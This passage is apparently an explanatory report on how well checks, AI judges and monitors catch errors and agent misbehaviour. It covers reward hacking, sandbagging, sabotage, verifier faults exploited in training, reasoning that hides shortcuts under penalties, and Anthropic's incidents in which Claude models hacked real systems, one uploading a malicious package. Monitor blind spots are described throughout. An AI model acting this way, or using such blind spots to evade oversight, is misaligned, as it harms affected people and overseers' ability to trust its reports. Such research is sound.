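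Earlier exchanges in a conversation can also shift a model's threshold for reporting errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, mathematical solutions that human annotators had found correct at every step, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some trials, the conversation already contained a finished exchange in which the model had checked a different problem and then carried out a repair. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this reduced the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions.

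The models did not become measurably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, although the test for this was less sensitive than the test for a shift in threshold. Most likely, they became more lenient and therefore missed more errors. Whether that is bad depends on how strict the model was at first. Ministral-3-14B initially rejected 69% of the correct solutions, so some leniency was welcome. But a team that reviews only flagged items would see fewer false alarms without knowing that the model was missing more errors.

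Long conversations are also hard to check, because two messages can each be fine on their own but reveal an error when read together. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions having just realised that they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To recognise a mistake here, a judge has to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart. The paper rates the agent's built-in judge as moderately good at catching faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, and very poor at catching faults that only the whole conversation reveals.

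An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch, people who read every transcript found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. The AI judge's notes did mention a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the order confirmation. But the judge could mark a conversation down only for misreading the customer's intent, lack of personalisation or the wrong "brand voice", and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. A bad score from the judge could not trigger the gate, because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

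The zero therefore reflects how the gate worked and is very little evidence of how many defects the judge would miss if someone acted on its notes. Connecting the gate to the judge's notes would create another problem, since a gate that responded to every note would have stopped 57% of the conversations. Better criteria would probably help more, because the judge had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that people eventually found, including losing track of an order and neglecting allergies.

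### Monitors of AI agents

AI companies also use judges to monitor their own AI agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which people review the activity that a monitor flags in the agents' transcripts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a dataset called MALT in 2025 for testing such monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Most of the misbehaviour is either reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, or sandbagging, where it deliberately performs worse than it could. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour.

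In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of METR's monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's model o3 had altered the program that scored its work so that the work always passed. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on what appears to be the same study, says that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

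A 5% false-alarm rate produces that ratio if about 3% of the logs contain reward hacking. The true share in everyday use may be lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success. If a monitor caught 98% of the misconduct in 2% of these sessions and raised false alarms on 5% of the others, reviewers would get about 169 real cases and 421 false ones. They could check that many, but would struggle to keep up if the monitor covered millions of sessions. Hall and Thompson conclude that monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet feasible for catching nearly every instance.

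The 98% also applies to a fairly easy kind of misbehaviour. METR warns that its dataset has few natural examples and that the sandbagging is often obvious, because most of it comes from agents that METR had instructed to sandbag. A language model then removed mentions of the instruction from the agents' reasoning. Subtler sabotage is harder to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had up to 90 minutes to judge whether a record of AI safety research contained sabotage. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. At one threshold they caught 51% of the sabotage with 31% false alarms, and at a lower one they caught 82% with 73% false alarms. If 1% of projects contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of those flagged at the first threshold would contain it, compared with 1% of projects picked at random.

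A small experiment at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. It tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would expose three saboteur models. The automated auditor exposed one on its own. A person found the other two only by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour.

More capable monitors seem to help. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a stronger monitor was better at separating reward hacking from honest failure. It measured strength by whether the model could do the task itself. A Gemini model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, one smaller model in two, and the other in none. A monitor that can't solve a problem would presumably struggle to recognise a fake solution.

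### Long logs, unread logs and missing work

Monitors do worse on the long, many-step logs that real agents produce. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive models without special training: Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 Nano. On 5,021 responses from six datasets, the best models were right more than 93% of the time. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, raised false alarms on 35% of the clean responses, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

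Two of the datasets, one of them MALT, consist of logs of an agent using tools over many steps. Of the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the cheating in these two than in the other four. The length of the logs may not be the reason, since the datasets also differ in their tasks, their types of cheating and how people labelled them. The test also doesn't cover very long logs, because Quan and colleagues left out everything above 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Hall and Thompson mention that when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, single transcripts often ran to millions of tokens.

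Reading everything is expensive, so some systems let simple rules decide which actions the monitor examines. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured what this costs in misses:

| Arrangement | Unsafe logs caught | False alarms | Tokens used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor without such rules | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Rules choose what it reads, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
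| Rules choose what it reads, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

With the untuned rules, the monitor caught less than half as many harmful actions as it had originally, presumably because it never saw many of them. After a language model tuned the rules and the monitor's instructions together, the catch rate came close to the original, with half the false alarms and less than a third of the text. It is harder to say how well the tuned rules would work against a new kind of attack.

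Omissions are also hard to detect, but for a different reason. The log may contain nothing to flag. An agent that cheats on a test has to write the cheat somewhere, usually in its code, while an agent that holds back effort, known as sandbagging, can submit plausible but mediocre work. METR found that monitors needed access to the agent's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, but that this access made little difference for detecting reward hacking. It adds that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

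### The incidents at Anthropic

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it examined three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, all happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on a practice machine. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

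Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online, so these were never scanned. In August, staff noticed the gap while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. They scanned the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

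The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases make a small test. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude also did not read the 98% of transcripts that the first stage had set aside.

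Of the four incidents, Anthropic was most concerned by one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

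Anthropic has several reasons to distrust that reasoning. When it showed fresh copies of the same model individual pieces of the evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When it edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

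The company then ran its monitors on the first three incidents to find out what they would have caught. The offline monitor was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with special instructions, followed by a second filter. The other system in this table is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect and can deny them:

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions that auto mode would have denied |
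|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | flagged the incident, but only because of what the model wrote about the harm | 7% |

When its input included the reasoning, the offline monitor treated the environment as a simulation and the attack as permitted. Anthropic then removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, and the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

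The third incident suggests that a monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning may also miss errors. The model eventually recognised, and wrote, that it was attacking real systems, and the monitor flagged that admission. It flagged none of the actions or results, perhaps because nobody could tell from these alone that any harm had occurred. In reward-hacking tests by Quan and colleagues, hiding the reasoning raised the AUROC of one small monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.78 to 0.85, but lowered that of Qwen Flash from 0.98 to 0.95. One option is to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any large disagreement, though this would double the reading and add false alarms.

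People made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written. METR had a related problem when it used AI models to read the transcripts in its Hugging Face investigation. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review.

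Other safeguards would have done better. Anthropic's classifiers for misuse in hacking flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But the company switches them off for legitimate hacking exercises because they flag those too. Its newest live monitors, which can block an agent's attempts to escape its test environment, reliably caught the behaviour in a replay of the incidents. But the company had built them only recently, and replaying known incidents can't show how they would handle a new one.

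## What happens to a check when a system is trained or selected to pass it?

Researchers mostly measure a check's error rates on work that nobody picked for its ability to pass. Developers also use checks to choose a passing answer from a system's many attempts at a problem, or to train the system by rewarding attempts that pass. These uses demand more of a check because they favour whatever it accepts, including the errors it misses.

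### Keeping an answer that passes

Suppose a system answers a hard problem correctly 10% of the time, and a check passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check passes 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the system is correct only 1% of the time, the check passes 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

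Drawing more answers doesn't change these shares, because each new answer that passes is as likely to be wrong as the last one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those that pass, or nothing if none passes. Writing p for the chance that an answer is right, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

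chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

where a = p(1 − f) and s = a + (1 − p)m

Here a is the chance that an answer is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N answers passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. For the two systems above, the formula gives these results:

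| Answers drawn | Right 10% of the time: finds a right answer | Submits a right answer | Right 1% of the time: finds a right answer | Submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 69% | nearly 100% | 17% |

Some problems are much harder than others, which makes extra attempts less useful. Iyengar notes that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would find a right answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

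Extra attempts can even raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose that on each attempt, a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 easy problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. After one attempt at each problem, the check from the example above will accept about 29 answers, 13% of them wrong. After 100 attempts at each, almost every problem will have an accepted answer, and 44% of these answers will be wrong. The share rises because the easy problems get accepted answers early, so most later acceptances are for hard problems.

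*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argued that letting a system try again until it passes works with a perfect check, but that unit tests and AI judges let some wrong answers through. According to Iyengar, the paper also found that the best number of attempts is often small. Every further attempt is another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes, which usually does more harm than no answer.

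Other ways of choosing an answer also have a ceiling. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers each MATH problem many times and submits its most common answer, its accuracy stays near 43%, even though it produces at least one right answer for 98% of the problems. If a system submits the answer a judge scores highest, the ceiling is the share of top-scoring answers that are right. The ceiling matters less when misses are rare and attempts are few. Iyengar proves that misses reduce the chance of success by at most the miss rate times the number of attempts, so with a miss rate of 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point.

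Repeated attempts can also get a wrong answer past a check. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker submitted known-wrong patches for tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt passed the tests in 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%.

### Stronger systems make errors that are harder to catch

The miss rate depends on which model made the mistakes as well as on the check, although these calculations treat it as a fixed property of the check. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge without reference answers that missed 32% of the wrong answers at the weaker end of a range of models and 83% at the stronger end. Iyengar found that misses also increase with the model's ability on three sets of programming problems. This is probably because a weak model's faulty program often crashes or fails on the first input, while a strong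 model's may fail only in an unusual case.

A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, but the improvement is smaller than the model's accuracy suggests. Suppose the weaker model is right 30% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the judge raises no false alarms. With the miss rates above, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 43% to 17%. If the miss rate had stayed at 32%, that share would have fallen to 7%.

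For checks that give a score, Iyengar attributes the rise in misses to the threshold. A threshold that suits a weak model is too lenient for a strong one, so a team should set it again for each new model. An ordinary test suite has no such threshold, so the remedy is to write better tests.

### Training with a check as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a check decides which attempts were successful:

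1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

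Suppose the check makes its mistakes at random. A right answer earns 1 unless the check raises a false alarm, so its average reward is 1 − f. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the check misses the error, so its average reward is m. Step 3 removes anything that all the answers have in common, which leaves only the difference between right and wrong answers:

J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − m − f

A perfect check has a J of 1. At a J of 0, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. When J is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average. On an ROC plot, J is the height of the check's point above the diagonal line that represents random guessing.

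Gupta and Joshi report that an AI judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Its J is therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If its errors were random, training with this judge would provide about half the learning signal of training with a perfect check. The rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of the right answers to these problems and passed no wrong ones has a J of 0.896.

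Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated the effect over a whole training run. Writing w for the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong, η for the size of the training steps and σ for the standard deviation in step 3:

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

The sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls, because none of the other quantities can be negative. If J is even slightly above 0, the share keeps shrinking towards zero, and random errors affect how long training takes but not where it ends. Late in training, if the false-alarm rate stays the same, halving J doubles the time needed to reach a given low share of wrong answers. The formula also gives a rate of change of zero when w is 1, because the model then produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

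Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while they corrupted the rewards. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. Noise also lowered the final scores. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but it might not close it if developers also use a KL penalty, a common safeguard that keeps the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J.

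### How much random error training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed the results for whole groups of answers at once, so that failed tests counted as passed and passed tests as failed. With up to 20% of the groups reversed, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of the score it reached with unaltered results. At 30% the loss was about two points, and from 40% the score dropped substantially. They measured the score on only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

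A reversed group teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn, but when 20% of groups are reversed, there are still four correct groups for each reversed one. Reversing individual answers seems to do more harm than reversing whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 with reversed answers and 0.891 with reversed groups, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

Models vary a lot in how many wrong rewards they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, which gives a J of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although a J of 0.4 predicts slower learning rather than failure.

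Both results may be partly due to the models used. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model's earlier training had apparently included many of the problems, and training it with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points. Training may therefore bring out what such a model has already learned, even when the rewards contain little information. Llama-3.1-8B can be unstable even without noise in the rewards. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on Python problems with correct rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

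### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In reinforcement learning, a check's errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the question or the answer. An examiner who sometimes misreads an answer makes random errors, while one who gives full marks to anything in neat handwriting makes systematic errors, which students can exploit by learning to write neatly instead of learning the subject.

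Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two under controlled conditions. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check the answer exactly, and planted one fault at a time in the check. These are the shares of new sums that two models got right after training:

| Fault in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
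|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

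The models got 20.6% and 16.2% right before training, so the "python" fault made them far worse. They had learned to write something that looked like Python code and then make up its output. With the "Certainly" fault, they began with that word and then mostly solved the sum as usual. They stopped improving because almost every answer now earned the full reward.

The formula for J fails here because it assumes that the error rates stay the same. When training begins, a check with such a fault can have a very low miss rate and therefore a J close to 1. But every answer that uses the trigger earns a reward, so such answers become more common. As they do, the miss rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards 0. With the fault that passes almost correct answers, the miss rate was close to 100% by about step 50 of a 500-step run.

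Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. The damage depended mainly on how often the model used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both went with worse answers, but the first was more common. It appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, and with this trigger the model ended up repeating its instructions and solving 2% of the sums. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and with that trigger the model still solved 89%. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the worst fault in the table did not harm it.

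Models can also do worse when trained with a check that misses fewer errors. The researchers changed the check to pass nearly right answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Each version passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training than the original check did, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to err in one direction.

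Triggers that work only some of the time are much less dangerous. When the word "python" made a wrong answer pass half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect check. One likely reason is that a right answer still received a higher reward on average than a wrong answer with the trigger.

Systematic false alarms did much less damage than systematic misses, because a model can learn to avoid false alarms but still has to solve the problem to pass. In an extreme test, the check rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than usual.

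Models also learn to exploit faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase announcing reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". Against a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers. But many faults go unexploited. In a study of incomplete unit tests for Python problems, the faulty tests inflated the rewards during training but didn't affect the model's accuracy on other problems. The number of faulty programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

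Using a better check occasionally can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with an exact one at every tenth step, which mostly fixed the cases in which training had stalled. Preventing the collapse took an exact check at every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Training the judge on known tricks can also help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of wrong answers the judge passed during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found tricks that worked on the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

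### Is an imperfect check good enough?

Plesner and colleagues say yes in their title, while Zhu and Kang, in another 2026 paper, call noisy data "destructive" to this kind of training. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two papers studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so no particular mistake earned a reward consistently, and they say these experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang put the model's own wrong answers into the answer key, so the same mistakes earned a reward every time. This reduced accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The damage was limited, presumably because each wrong answer in the key rewards a mistake on only one question, whereas the word "python" worked on every question.

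The type of error doesn't explain everything, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random reversals, and real judges don't fit neatly into one type. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The model's score rose from 0.487 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the tests were actually run. Nearly half of the improvement was therefore lost with the weaker judge. These were single runs, and they can't show whether the weaker judge did more harm because of the number of its errors or their pattern.

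A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is at best a rough guide to how well it will work in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a checker that was far more accurate than a common answer matcher added only 0.8 points when developers used it for training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and searching for tricks that make AI judges approve wrong answers.

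### Penalties on written reasoning

If a check also reads a model's reasoning, the model can learn to pass by changing what it writes and not what it does. Google reported such a case in October 2026. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. This was a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

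| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end of the run as at the beginning. By then, a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed at least 36.4% of them.

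Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the check. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because training can encourage shortcuts without a penalty on reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help separate these causes.

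Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that developers must leave some useful evidence of bad intentions out of the reward. But METR found that monitors need the written reasoning to detect an agent that is holding back effort, and a penalty could make the reasoning useless for this.

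## What happens when the sources a checker consults are wrong?

To check a claim such as whether a minister resigned last week, a program has to look for evidence, because a language model's training data can't settle it and no test suite covers it. The program's verdict therefore depends on what evidence it finds and how it interprets that evidence.

### The steps of a check

Take an invented example. A travel assistant has written that the museum in a small town is free on Sundays. This used to be true, but since last year the museum has charged for every Sunday except the first of the month. A program that checks the claim against sources typically works in five steps:

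1. It turns the claim into a search query, such as the museum's name and "Sunday admission".
2. A search engine or database returns a list of documents.
3. The program picks a few passages from them, because it can't give the model everything.
4. A language model weighs the passages.
5. The model gives a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information.

Any of these steps can go wrong:

- **Nothing relevant found.** The query leaves out the town, and all the results are about other museums.
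- **Missing counter-evidence.** The search returns a news article about the introduction of free Sundays but not the notice that ended them, or it returns the notice and the program doesn't select it.
- **An outdated or false page.** The museum's old visitor page is still online, with no date on it.
- **Copies of one origin.** Four travel sites took their information from the old page, so the model sees five sources that agree.
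- **Good evidence misread.** The model gets the current price list, reads "free on the first Sunday of each month" and treats it as support.

Missing counter-evidence is probably the hardest of these to notice. The article about the introduction of free Sundays is accurate, on topic and from a good newspaper, but it still leads to the wrong verdict. Many programs search for text that resembles the claim. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* that similar wording does not guarantee that a passage is relevant to the claim. A page that repeats a false claim may well resemble it more closely than the correction does.

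The third verdict, "not enough information", complicates the count of misses and false alarms because its effect depends on what happens next. If a person then looks into the claim, the verdict works as a flag. But if the travel assistant publishes every claim the checker hasn't refuted, the verdict is a miss when the claim is false.

### Where the errors arise

A checker's overall accuracy doesn't show which step failed, so *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to the evidence at each step. The test used 193 claims derived from Wikipedia and 100 real-world claims from the web. Human annotators had already identified the evidence and the right verdict for each claim. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged each claim using at most eight passages.

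They ran the check twice. The first time, the program searched small collections that held only passages the annotators had picked, so it could hardly fail to find the evidence. The second time, it searched all of Wikipedia (about 21 million passages) or, for the web claims, large collections of archived pages. These are the errors on the 228 claims that had evidence to find:

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
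|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The program found it but did not select it | 2 | 3 |
| The program failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| The model had all the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, nine in ten errors happened after the program had found it. In the full collections, about three quarters of the errors occurred when the evidence never reached the model. The whole increase in errors came from the web claims, and errors on the Wikipedia claims stayed at 27.

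The second column is less certain than the first. For web claims, evidence counts as complete if the model received at least one passage from every page the annotators had cited, even if it was the wrong passage. Some of the 20 errors in the second-to-last row may therefore be search failures too. A missing page also didn't necessarily cause the error. Of 60 web claims with a cited page missing from the collection, the program still got 23 right.

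For detection, the most important figure is how many false claims the checker refuted. It refuted 42 of the 66 false web claims with the small collections and 20 with the full ones, so it failed to refute 36% and 70% respectively. With the small collections, it labelled 19 of the 24 unrefuted claims "not enough information".

Many of those verdicts came from a safeguard, a set of fixed rules that replaced the model's verdict with "not enough information" if it seemed poorly supported. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The program found a sentence according to which the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

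Another rule was meant for claims about what someone had said, which it identified using a list of verbs. It was wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" can be a verb. In the small collections, this rule withdrew ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. Altogether, the rules reduced the number of right verdicts on the 100 web claims from 71 to 65, while a program that called every claim false would have got 66 right.

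The opposite problem appeared with 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled as lacking evidence. The checker recognised 49 of them as such with the small collections but only 14 with the full ones. The small collections often contained nothing on the topic, so it was easy to abstain. The whole of Wikipedia nearly always contained something related, and the checker then usually gave a definite verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't examine whether some of these verdicts were justified, so part of the drop may be due to wrong labels.

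A larger model would not necessarily have abstained less when the evidence was available. Ten models judged identical passages for 215 claims that were clearly true or false, and for each model, between 17 and 82 of these claims ended as "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter model had 17, the fewest, and a related model with 122 billion parameters had 28.

### Does more searching help?

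Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways of searching again when evidence is missing, including an agent that chose its own searches and decided when to stop. In the full collections, the agent called the model eight to eleven times per claim, compared with about once for a single search, but gave it complete evidence less often. On 714 further claims, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with the agent than with a single search, though the uncertainty range includes a gain of about 2 points. The agent used the same small model, and stronger models may search better.

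Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found similar limits with two somewhat larger open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. Their agents answered hard questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so the researchers knew which pages held the answers. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of those pages found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, well within the uncertainty.

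One reason is that an agent has to decide which pages to open from only a title and a short preview of each result. When the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of the runs. When the researchers gave the agents the passage directly, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, but Nemotron did so in only 21 of 52. In 19 of its other runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

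The same study measured how often agents adopt a wrong hint. In some runs, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, usually one that the same model had given earlier without searching. This hint raised the share of runs that ended with that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The share of right answers did not clearly fall (it went from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron), so the hinted answer mostly replaced other failures. Adopting a wrong hint is a bad mistake for a checker, because the claim it has to check is itself a hint.

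Pressure from the user can outweigh good evidence. In a separate test that involved no searching, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron was right 73% of the time when the conversation contained no hint, 57% when it contained a confident wrong answer, and 40% when the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. Two of the other models lost less than four points in that last condition. The fourth, gpt-oss, fell from 95% to 82%, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

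### The position and amount of evidence

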